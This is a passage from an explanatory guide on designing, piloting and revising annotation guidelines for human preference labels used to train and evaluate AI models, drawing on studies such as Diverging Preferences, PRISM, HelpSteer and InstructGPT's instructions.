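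The labels were useful despite the low agreement. The reward model trained on them chose the better answer in 86% of a separate set of comparisons, on which people averaged 75%. The largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because training averages over many workers. Loose instructions can therefore be good enough for training if the developer is content with the crowd's average idea of "helpful", but they are a poor choice if the developer wants a specific behaviour.

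### How much disagreement is taste?

If most disagreement about model outputs were carelessness, descriptive annotation would mainly record noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most of it reflects what people like. They obtained the individual labels behind two existing datasets:

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of outputs | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
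| Annotators | 189, from Prolific | About 1,000 in the US, from Scale AI |
| Labels per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Method | Direct comparison | Separate scores from 1 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which output was better, unless all of them had at most a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one output while others strongly preferred the other.

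The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten types. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
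| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One output complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |

The career-advice example probably falls under length, and perhaps also under prompts with several readings, which affect intent labels too. The datasets may differ on safety and refusals because MultiPref includes some prompts that Anthropic collected to provoke harmful replies. Even the last cause, mistakes by the model, doesn't imply careless workers, since one annotator may miss a mistake and another may consider it minor.

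The claim that taste explains most disagreement is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not ask the annotators for their reasons. Instead, three of the researchers inferred the causes from the text. When they checked each other on 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58 under a strict test that counted only exact matches between sets of causes. With partial credit, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. This moderate agreement is still too weak to settle why the annotators disagreed. When one answer is much longer than the other, a researcher can also easily name length as the cause even if the dissenting annotator misread the task.

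The number of diverging pairs doesn't show whether annotators' tastes differ, either. Suppose four annotators have identical tastes and each chooses the wrong output one time in ten. All four will choose the same output in about 66% of pairs (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴), and at least one will dissent in the other 34%. The real datasets allowed ties and excluded weak disagreements, so this rate doesn't apply to them directly, but ordinary slips could still produce a lot of apparent divergence. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides are better evidence of differing tastes, because someone who slips on a close call is less likely to report a strong preference.

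Showing annotators some pairs again would help separate differences in taste from mistakes. Researchers could also ask annotators to explain a sample of their choices. Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies in which researchers examine each disagreement and ask whether a clearer task would have prevented it.

Whether people disagree about length or headings from taste or from inattention matters more in a descriptive project, because only stable differences between people are worth recording. In a prescriptive project, the developer can write a rule in either case.

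### Reward models on divided pairs

A reward model could in principle learn that opinion is divided and give the two outputs similar scores, but it is unlikely to do so if the researchers keep only the majority choice.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and on all the individual labels. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's majority labels, predicted helpfulness on the 1-to-5 scale. Its scores for the two outputs in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they diverged. The gap was 1.34 when annotators had strong preferences in both directions, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The model therefore scored the outputs in a sharply disputed pair almost as far apart as those in an agreed pair.

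Training on every individual label made the gaps smaller but did not help the models recognise disputes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 at this task. The team's own models, which predict a range of scores for each output, reached 0.58 to 0.65. On MultiPref, one of them also matched the standard model's accuracy at picking the preferred output (66.4% against 66.3%). Keeping individual labels is therefore of limited use unless the reward model can represent disagreement, and even the team's models detected it poorly.

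### Datasets that keep each person's view

Several datasets preserve individual views by design. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents the most openly descriptive of these, built with 1,500 Prolific participants born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and their values, then had conversations, many on controversial subjects, with 21 language models. They rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guideline on what makes a reply good. Each rating is linked to the participant's profile.

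With these links, Kirk and colleagues could test how much the choice of participants matters. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. No model satisfied a majority, and US participants chose even the most popular one at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others. Because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, two people rarely judged the same replies, and differences between groups partly reflect what each group talked about. The sample is also limited to English speakers and is disproportionately white, Western and educated.

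Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, addressed the first weakness with Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same outputs. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices, a kind of evidence that the study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 lacked. The earlier DICES dataset also has several annotators per conversation and records their demographics, but it covers only safety.

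Annotators can express preferences only among the replies they are shown. If a religious user and a secular user compare four secular replies, they may well agree, but their agreement won't show how their values differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that their values varied widely, while 21 language models mostly expressed secular and individualist ones. When the team drew four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained a reply that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

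Bai and colleagues' workers largely used their own judgement, but the public version of the data has one annotator per prompt and does not show which worker supplied which label. A descriptive project has to plan before collection to store worker identities and give some items to many people.

### Does a written standard silence minorities?

The developer usually decides which view the guideline will express. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that this process can disregard the beliefs of minorities if marginalised people have no part in it. Annotators who disagree with the guideline must then label against their own convictions, and the finished dataset contains no record of their disagreement.

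Supporters of a written standard reply that people can at least read it, challenge it and hold its writers responsible. This is a good argument when the developer publishes the guideline. Otherwise, outsiders depend on leaks, as when Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators reached the press through a whistleblower in 2021.

Descriptive annotation does not protect minorities by itself either, because a majority vote also removes their answers. The outcome also depends on who takes part. In one experiment, Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 100 US participants choose a model for everyone. All-white groups tended to choose models that raised the average rating across the whole population, but non-white participants were worse off than when a representative group chose.

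A written standard can reduce the bias in annotators' personal judgements. Earlier research found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that targeted instructions reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels. The remaining bias is relevant to recruitment. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that a precise rulebook makes it acceptable to hire annotators who don't share the experience of the people under attack. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group even with a precise rulebook. Their advice is safer because every guideline has gaps that annotators fill from their own experience.

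### Choosing by intended use

A project needs a written standard if the developer should settle disagreements between careful annotators. If users should settle them instead, the project needs a sample of workers who resemble those users and report their own views. The table applies this rule to four common uses and draws on Coyne's recommendations for the last three.

| Intended use | Approach | Question for the annotator | What disagreement means |
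|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model to follow a policy | Prescriptive | Which output follows the guideline better? | A mistake or a gap in the guideline |
| Check factual accuracy | Prescriptive, with knowledgeable annotators | Which output is more accurate? | At least one annotator is wrong |
| Learn what users like or find offensive | Descriptive | Which output would you rather receive? | People differ, or someone slipped |
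| Decide how a model handles political controversy | Descriptive, with a representative group | What should the model do? | The group needs a fair way to decide |

Workers can reasonably judge style by a written standard or by their own views. Coyne would usually leave style to the developer, who has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. But length and format cause much of the disagreement in preference data, so a developer who wants to please users has good reason to ask them what they prefer.

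Few projects fit a single row, because "better" usually combines several qualities. Coyne therefore recommends splitting the task and collecting labels for each quality in the way that suits it. For the career advice, annotators could first use a written rule to check whether each output contains the five ideas the user asked for, and then say which output they would find more useful. The developer would still have to decide how much each answer counts, and Coyne points out that this decision can also follow either the developer's standard or the users' views.

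## What should a guideline for comparing model outputs contain?

A guideline for comparing two outputs should tell workers what counts as good, which quality matters more when the outputs have different strengths, and what to do when the answer still isn't clear. Where the guideline is incomplete, workers use their own judgment, and even careful workers will judge differently.

Workers don't always notice such gaps, since a person can have a clear idea of the task that differs from everyone else's. All 19 contractors who answered the InstructGPT team's survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear, yet the contractors who labelled the training data disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

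The team's long published excerpt from the instructions for its final evaluation covers most of what a guideline needs. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia have published guidelines for three related projects. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), workers rated each output by itself. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the same outputs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) revised the instructions for a larger dataset that includes questions about science and programming and questions in 13 languages other than English.

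### Purpose and definitions

InstructGPT's instructions begin by explaining that the worker will see a task from a user and several outputs meant to help with it. Users may state the task outright or only imply it, for example by pasting a series of film reviews, each followed by its sentiment, and ending with a review that has none. The worker should infer that the user wants the missing sentiment. Without this explanation, one worker might prefer an output that supplies the missing sentiment while another prefers one that writes a further review.

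The instructions then define three criteria. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps them complete the task. It uses clear language, answers the question the user meant even if they worded it badly, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. It asks for clarification when a request is too confusing, avoids rambling, and doesn't invent context. For instance, a polite email reply shouldn't say the user can't come if the user never said so.

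A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary should contain only what is in the original text. If a question rests on a false premise, the output should correct it. For example, the answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should be that she didn't, rather than that the reason is unclear.

A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people and no damage to property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. Examples of harm include denigrating a group, adding sexual or violent content that nobody asked for, and giving bad real-world advice.

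These definitions stop workers from using the same word to mean different things. Without them, one worker might call bad advice unhelpful and another might call it harmful. The team classed bad advice as harmful, which affects the result because harmlessness usually outranks helpfulness.

The definition of "helpful" lists good behaviours without ranking them, so both workers in the career-advice example could cite it to defend their choices.

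*HelpSteer2-Preference* defines following instructions more exactly. If a user asks for a five-day itinerary in Portugal that focuses on surfing, the worker checks whether the output is an itinerary, covers five days, stays in Portugal and includes a lot of surfing. The core request matters more than the details. Workers judge a table under this criterion if the user asked for it, but judge unrequested neat formatting under a lower one. By this standard, the output with five short career ideas is better.

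### Which criterion wins

In InstructGPT's final evaluation, workers normally ranked the more truthful and harmless output above the more helpful one. The more helpful output could win only if it met three conditions:

1. It was much more helpful than the other.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task was not in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

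Suppose a user wants a plan for learning the guitar. One output gives a detailed weekly schedule but misdates the founding of a guitar maker. The other contains no errors but only recommends regular practice. The schedule can win because it meets all three conditions. If the user had asked about a medicine's dose, a detailed output with a small error would lose to a vaguer but accurate one.

The team added a rule for outputs that are similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Workers should give the lower rank to the output more likely to harm the end user, or mark a tie if they can't tell which that is.

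The rule still depends on what each worker means by "much" and "slightly", and the list of high-stakes domains ends in "etc." The list doesn't include career advice, although bad advice to resign could harm a user more than a mistake on a loan application. If two workers agree on each of the three conditions 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three only 73% of the time (0.9³), although they may sometimes choose the same output even when they disagree on a condition.

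With only two criteria, the rule can be simpler. In a separate test, the InstructGPT team asked workers to judge how well models continued a sentence without toxic language. If all the outputs were plausible, workers were to prioritize differences in toxicity over differences in plausibility. However, the guideline mistakenly includes an example in which two plausible outputs would score 2 on the plausibility scale, which runs from 1 to 7, with 7 being excellent. A worker who takes that number literally will misunderstand when the rule applies.

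*HelpSteer2-Preference* uses a fixed order of priorities with no exceptions: following instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity. This order is easy to apply, but it favours an incorrect answer in the requested format over a correct answer in the wrong format. Under the guideline's definitions of preference strength, however, a correct answer is "much better" than an incorrect one. Two workers who rely on different parts of the guideline could therefore choose opposite winners.

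The revised version in *HelpSteer3-Preference* deals with this conflict by putting instructions and accuracy under one criterion and asking annotators to judge the overall effect of errors instead of counting them. In its example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One output correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first despite its having more errors, because the user mainly wanted to know who won.

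The same revision put overall helpfulness at the top of the order. Workers rate each output from 1 to 5 for helpfulness before comparing the outputs, and their choice should be consistent with these ratings. But the most important step is now a summary judgement, so two workers who weigh number and depth differently will rate the career-advice outputs differently and choose different winners, each consistent with their own ratings.

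The two projects also handled high-stakes requests differently. InstructGPT's workers judged them more strictly, while HelpSteer3's workers skipped any prompt that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, or for unsafe content, even in fiction. Skipping these prompts removes some of the hardest disagreements, but the remaining labels give a reward model no direct evidence about how to answer such prompts.

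### Ties, invalid pairs and doubt

A worker may not choose a winner because the outputs are equally good, because both are unacceptable, or because the worker can't tell which is better. If the form has one button for all three situations, or none, workers will report the same situation in different ways.

InstructGPT's researchers encouraged ties, but Wang and colleagues at Nvidia removed them from HelpSteer2-Preference so that workers would have to choose and would look closely at small differences. Workers chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid. If two responses seemed otherwise tied, workers were told to slightly prefer the shorter one.

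Even without a tie button, some workers wrote in their explanations that the two responses were equal. When the researchers averaged the three most similar labels for each pair, 22% of pairs rounded to zero, and they left these out of training. For example, two slight preferences for one response and one slight preference for the other average to −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to zero. Forcing a choice records which response each worker leans toward, but the project still needs a rule for pairs whose labels nearly cancel out.

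A tie-break rule can also create a pattern in the data. If every worker resolves ties in favour of the shorter response, they will agree with each other, and the reward model will learn to favour shorter responses. A developer may want this to counteract long-winded models, but the agreement then comes from the rule and is not evidence of which response users prefer.

The option to reject both outputs prevents meaningless choices. In an example from the same guideline, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other says 10 pm. Both are wrong, since the answer is 4 am or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Workers who had to choose one might pick whichever read better, and the reward model would learn to prefer one false answer to another.

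The "neither" option needs a narrow definition, especially if one vote can remove a pair. *HelpSteer2-Preference* discarded only the individual "neither" votes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* removed the whole pair after a single such vote, but let workers choose "neither" only when they had rated both responses 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness.

Workers need a separate option for doubt, because a tie should mean that they judged the two outputs equal, not that they couldn't verify a claim about chemistry. *HelpSteer2* asked workers how confident they were in their rating of correctness, with "not confident" for cases where they couldn't verify key information. Researchers can send those items to someone with more knowledge. If workers have to record doubt as a tie or a slight preference, researchers can't identify those items.

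InstructGPT's instructions end with a test for borderline cases. Workers choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help with the task, and use their best judgement if that doesn't settle the matter. The test is easy to understand, but it relies on workers' own preferences, while the rest of the guideline is prescriptive. Labels for the hardest items may therefore record workers' tastes, and the labels alone don't show which items these are.

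### What to ignore and which tools to use

Workers often notice things that the developer doesn't want them to judge, so a guideline should say what to ignore. Some users in the data behind *HelpSteer2* addressed the model as ChatGPT, although other models had written the responses. *HelpSteer2* instructed workers to ignore whether a response accepted the name or corrected the user, unless it mattered to the request. If earlier turns in a conversation made no sense, workers were to judge how well the final response handled them.

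Other rules of this kind prevent double counting. In the HelpSteer3 guideline, length normally has no direct effect on the comparison. A response padded with irrelevant detail is marked down for clarity, and one that omits something important is marked down for completeness. Without this rule, one worker might penalise a padded response twice, for its padding and for its length, while another penalises it once. Small typing errors matter only if the responses are otherwise equal.

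A rule about which tools workers may use prevents disagreements caused by differences in effort. A worker who looks up the football championship will choose Spain, while one who relies on memory may choose England. HelpSteer2-Preference instructed workers to search the internet when they were unsure about facts. HelpSteer3 also encouraged searching but prohibited language models, because Wang and colleagues wanted human judgements. A rule against chatbots should also cover the AI-written summaries that many search engines now show above their results.

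Workers may not search even when they are allowed to. Anthropic's workers had written instructions not to reward invented websites, but they still often preferred replies with dead links. Researchers can make checking part of the task by asking workers, for a sample of items, to give the address of the page they used.

| | InstructGPT, final evaluation | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
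|---|---|---|---|
| First priority | Truthfulness and harmlessness | Following instructions | Overall helpfulness |
| Outputs equally good | Mark a tie | Prefer the shorter slightly | Prefer the shorter slightly |
| High-stakes advice | Stricter trade-off rule | No separate rule | Skip the prompt |
| Checking facts | Not covered in the published excerpt | Search when unsure | Search encouraged, language models prohibited |
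| Written reason | Not covered in the published excerpt | Free text, about 100 words on average | One or two sentences |

### How examples steer workers

Definitions don't specify how serious a fault is. Examples with reasons can show this, and workers can apply the same reasoning to other responses. In one example from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a user wants a list of four ways to increase oxygen emissions, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. One response does this, while the other uses capitals and wrongly claims that exercise increases oxygen emissions. The first is rated "much better", and the explanation names both faults in the second.

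Workers may also learn unintended lessons from examples. In two of the published guideline's three examples with a winner, about photosynthesis and renewable energy, the longer response wins, and both explanations mention its additional information. Yet the written rules penalise irrelevant extra information and give ties to the shorter response. In an example from *HelpSteer2*, the response "No" to a yes-or-no question gets 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3. Workers who imitate examples more than they apply rules could learn to prefer longer responses from the first guideline and shorter ones from the second.

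An example can also blur a definition. The renewable-energy responses are both correct and cover similar points, and the explanation is only that "one could consider" the first better. This sounds like a matter of taste, which should be rated "slightly better" under the same guideline.

Some evidence suggests that workers pay more attention to what the guideline tells them to check. For programming questions, Wang and colleagues asked HelpSteer3 workers to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established styles. Workers' reasons for their choices included words about length or detail 38.0% of the time for programming prompts and 31.3% for general prompts. Words about simplicity or difficulty appeared in 12.5% and 8.6% of reasons, respectively. The researchers attribute both differences to the extra instructions, but code and ordinary prose also differ in many other ways.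 A clean test would give two random groups of workers different guidelines for the same items.

An easy precaution is to vary the examples in every respect that shouldn't matter. The winner should sometimes be the longer output and sometimes the shorter, and should appear first about as often as second. Then the only thing the winners have in common is the quality the writer wants to teach.

### Ratings, choices and preference strength

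The answer format also affects the label. Developers often prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect people to find it easier to pick the better output than to score each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness.

The 33 annotators were students on a graduate computer science course. In one task they rated every response from 1 to 5. In the other they chose A, B or neither and marked the difference as none, a little or much. The same two people labelled each pair in both tasks, at different times and in a different order. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences by comparing the scores of the two responses.

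| Agreement between two annotators | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the original scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference: A, B or neither | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa on that preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither ratings nor direct choices were clearly more reliable. Even when the same person did both, their ratings implied the same preference as their direct choice in only 60% of cases. The two formats also produced disagreement on different pairs. The overlap between the pairs with the largest disagreements in each format was only 0.25, where 1 means the same pairs.

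Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that ratings and comparisons may measure related but different things. That is possible, but they didn't have anyone repeat the same task in the same format. People also change their answers when the format stays the same, as the ten chatbot users did on about a third of their repeated comparisons. The 40% of mismatches between formats must include some of this ordinary inconsistency, but the study doesn't show how much. With only two annotators per item, chance also partly determines which items show a large disagreement.

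The instructions in this study were deliberately vague. After an hour of training, annotators had to judge "quality" without a definition. The result is good evidence that changing the response format doesn't make up for a vague guideline, but weaker evidence about how the formats compare when the guideline is detailed.

Comparisons can capture differences that a five-point rating scale is too coarse to record. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, workers rated both responses and then compared them. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. This correlation is probably inflated, because a worker who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Yet 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had an overall preference for one response.

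Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The weighting multiplies each pair's training penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". In the earlier example of a careless label, the penalty was 1.31. If the careless worker had also marked the choice as "much better", the penalty would have been 3.94. Strength labels can make the data more informative, but they increase the penalty from some mistakes.

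The gaps between the scores are small, and the researchers used RewardBench itself to select the best version of each model, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere. Using both kinds of label gave the best result, which is a reason to collect both if the budget allows. If a team can afford only one, comparisons are enough to decide which of two models people prefer, but it needs ratings to find out whether either is good enough to release.

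Strength labels need definitions because "slightly" and "much" mean different things to different people. HelpSteer3's guideline defines them by the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. A difference of 0 or 1 points means "slightly better", 1 or 2 means "better", and 2 or more means "much better". These ranges overlap, so workers who agree on both ratings can still choose different strengths.

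Judging by the HelpSteer3 labels, groups of workers use the scale differently. Most overall preferences on general, science and programming prompts clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while those on multilingual prompts clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual workers may have been trained differently, since they came from a different vendor, Translated, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Neither explanation is enough alone. The HelpSteer2-Preference labels also clustered around zero, although they came from Scale AI, the vendor for the other three groups. The programming prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones, yet their labels clustered around "better". A team that combines strength labels from several groups should first have the groups label some of the same pairs.

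### Asking workers for reasons

A written reason can show whether a worker used the intended criteria. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, workers explained every choice in a free-text box with little guidance on what to write. The researchers removed the 7.6% of explanations that never stated which response was better. HelpSteer3's workers wrote one or two sentences (10 to 50 words), began with the better response and the strength of the preference, and had to avoid vague statements. Their explanations were on average less than half as long as those in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and fewer used words related to correctness (49.4% against 67.7%). Shorter reasons take less time to write and check but leave more unexplained.

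To find out what influenced the HelpSteer2-Preference workers, Wang and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about one explanation for each of 6,618 pairs. According to the model, 77.5% of the explanations discussed helpfulness and 61.4% discussed correctness. Qualities close to the intended criteria, such as being informative or well written, appeared in 90.1%. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as a friendly or persuasive tone, and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors, meaning that a response matched the user's way of writing or agreed with their beliefs. The researchers take this as a sign that the guideline kept workers focused on substance.

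The figures describe the reasons workers gave, which may not be the real reasons for their choices. Workers knew from the guideline which reasons were acceptable, so someone drawn to the friendlier response could sincerely write that it was clearer. The sample also favours the intended criteria, because the researchers excluded explanations from workers whose choice differed from the overall result, and those workers may have used other criteria.

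Researchers can test for hidden influences on workers' choices by changing one feature of an output at a time. If workers often prefer the friendlier of two responses with identical content, tone affects their choices, whatever reasons they give. Their explanations are still useful for finding misunderstandings, such as a worker who thinks the shorter output must always win.

The explanations were less useful for training. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to write the explanation and then name the winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a similar model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0.

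### Recording the rule

Workers usually choose first and explain afterwards, so they can easily find a respectable reason for any choice. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) reverse the order in *Let Guidelines Guide You*. In their guideline-centred method, annotators see a list of rules but not the labels, and record which rules apply to an item. The researchers then convert the rules into labels. They reject asking annotators for both rules and labels, because annotators could decide on the label first and then look for a matching rule.

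The team tested the method on 200 sentences from news articles, which annotators had to classify as subjective or objective using 12 rules. One pair of annotators assigned labels in the usual way and another pair recorded rules. Each pair worked through two batches of 100 sentences.

| | Usual method | Recording rules |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha on labels, first and second batch | 0.54 and 0.62 | 0.46 and 0.58 |
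| Alpha on rules, first and second batch | Not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |
| Average time per batch | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

Recording rules did not improve agreement on the labels, but it revealed disagreement that the labels alone would have missed. The second pair recorded different rules for 115 of the 200 sentences. In 66 of these (57%), the rules led to the same label, so an agreement score based on labels would have counted them as agreement. The first pair reported relying more on their own criteria as the work went on and consulting the guideline mainly for difficult sentences. That may be harmless if they had learned the rules by then, but their labels don't show whether they had.

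The study had two people in each group, so it can't separate the effect of the method from the annotators' habits. It also concerns single sentences, while comparing outputs requires weighing several rules against each other. Developers could adapt the method by having workers record facts about each output, such as whether it contains five ideas or a false claim, and letting software apply the order of priority. They could then change the order without buying new labels. This might have helped the InstructGPT team, which used different priorities in training and evaluation.

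The main obstacle is the extra time. Recording rules for every item takes two and a half times as long as usual, which few projects could manage. Recording them for one item in ten would add about 15% to the total time and still show which rules workers confuse.

### One guideline rewritten

Many of these points fit on half a page. Suppose a developer's first draft reads "Choose the more helpful answer." A fuller version could read as follows:

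> You are helping to train an assistant for the general public. Follow this page even where your own taste differs.
>
> 1. List what the user asked for, including any number, length or format.
> 2. Compare the answers on these points in order and stop at the first clear difference. (a) Safety: does the answer contain advice or a false statement that could hurt the user? (b) Requests: does it do everything on your list? (c) Use: could the user act on it without asking again? (d) Clarity: is it easy to read?
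> 3. An answer that misses a request can still be better if the user could not act on anything in the other answer.
> 4. Ignore tone, decoration and the order of the answers. Ignore length unless it makes an answer harder to use.
> 5. Choose "much better" if the other answer is harmful or misses the main request, "better" if it misses a detail, and "slightly better" if only (c) or (d) separates them. Choose "about the same" if nothing does, and "neither" if both are harmful or miss the main request.
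> 6. You may use a search engine for up to five minutes. Do not use chatbots or AI summaries. If you still cannot tell, tick "unsure".
> 7. Write down the letter of the point that decided your choice and the words in the answer that show it.
>
> Example 1: A user wants three dinners without nuts. One answer names three, and the other describes two in detail. The first is better under (b) because only it gives three.
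>
> Example 2: A user asks how to descale a kettle. One answer says "use vinegar", and the other gives the amount, the soaking time and how to rinse. The second is slightly better under (c) because the user can follow it without asking again.

The shorter answer wins in the first example and the longer one in the second, so that workers don't learn a rule about length.

We can now apply both versions to the request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Output A has five lines, including "take an evening class" and "find a mentor". Output B has three paragraphs, one of which suggests listing the tasks that felt worthwhile in the past month and asking a manager for more of them.

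Under the first draft, a worker who values the requested number chooses A, one who values depth chooses B, and both have followed the instruction. Under the longer version, neither output is harmful, so (a) doesn't separate them. Under (b), A gives five ideas and B gives three. The exception in rule 3 doesn't apply, because the user could sign up for an evening class. A is therefore "better", but not "much better", since B still answers the main request. A worker who personally prefers B should still choose A and write down (b).

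This agreement depends on the developer's decision that giving the requested number of ideas matters more than depth. If most users mean "five" loosely, the model may learn to add two weak ideas to three good ones. Asking users which answer they prefer could reveal that mistake, but improving the guideline's wording can't.

The longer version also has gaps. Suppose the last two lines of output A are "find a mentor" and "look for someone experienced to guide you". A worker who counts lines finds five and chooses A. A worker who counts ideas finds four, concludes that both outputs miss the request, and may move on to (c) and choose B. One more sentence would settle it: "Count ideas, not lines, and if both answers miss the number, prefer the one that comes closer." A guideline writer is unlikely to anticipate every such case, but a pilot can reveal many of them.

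## How is a guideline tested and revised before the main collection?

A pilot is a trial run of the labelling on a small sample. Its main purpose is to find questions the guideline doesn't answer, such as whether "find a mentor" and "look for someone experienced to guide you" count as one idea or two.

### One round of the cycle

1. Draw a random sample of the items that the project will label. Hand-picked hard cases can reveal problems too, but only a random sample shows how common each problem is.
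2. Have three to five people label every item without talking to each other and write a short reason for each choice.
3. Calculate agreement before anyone discusses the answers.
4. Sort the disagreements by cause.
5. Change the guideline, and tie each change to a particular disagreement.
6. Label fresh items with the new version. People remember the old items and what the group decided about them, so repeating those items would make the guideline look better than it is.

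In *PrionNER* (2026), the two annotators revised their guideline, independently labelled 70 new biomedical abstracts, and measured their agreement before discussing their differences.

Pilot batches are often small. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 items. If a type of case makes up 2% of the data, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Researchers can expect to find as many rare cases in three rounds of 50 as in one round of 150, and they can also test their corrections to the guideline in the later rounds.

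*What About Emotions?* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2025) describes a full cycle of testing and revising a guideline for labelling sentences from app reviews with eight emotions. One researcher drafted the guideline, then independently labelled the same batch as a second researcher to find gaps. Then all five researchers labelled another batch and met to link each disagreement to a specific change, such as a new example or a clearer boundary between two emotions. Average kappa was 0.52 in that joint round and 0.69 over the later rounds. The finished guideline had ten pages and 48 examples.

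The team also counted which labels each pair of annotators confused. For "I just love this notebook", two annotators chose joy and a third chose trust. These counts show where a guideline needs a clearer boundary between labels, which a single agreement score would not. Annotators took about 11 minutes to read the guideline and 38 minutes to label 100 sentences, so a round with five people required about four hours of work, plus the meeting. Comparing long outputs would take longer than labeling sentences.

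### Sorting disagreements by cause

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Both outputs contain fewer than the five ideas requested, and workers don't know which to prefer | Add a rule |
| Unclear rule | Workers draw the line between "better" and "much better" in different places | Define the line and add an example on each side |
| Careless error | A worker overlooks one of the five ideas | Correct the label and leave the guideline alone |
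| Real ambiguity | A user asks for a "light" summary, which could mean short or humorous | Mark the item as ambiguous or keep all the answers |

The cause of a disagreement is rarely clear from the labels alone, so annotators should write down their reasons before they hear anyone else's. Patterns across items also help: the problem is probably the annotator when one person disagrees with everyone else on many kinds of item, and probably the guideline when the whole group splits on one kind.

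*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had both problems. Its annotators looked for arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Over four training sets, alpha rose from 0.100 to 0.412, and rose more sharply after the researchers set an explicit limit on which content counted, in place of a loose indication. A later review found that one annotator had made systematic errors throughout, and the researchers left that person out of the main collection.

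When several annotators make the same mistake, the guideline's wording is worth rechecking. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), students labelled the opinions in German restaurant reviews by topic. Two of them marked topics as "neutral" when a sentence never mentioned them, instead of leaving them blank. Finding the same mistake twice in a pilot would justify adding a sentence such as "leave a topic blank if the review does not mention it", even though the students had a written guideline and a video and could simply have been careless.

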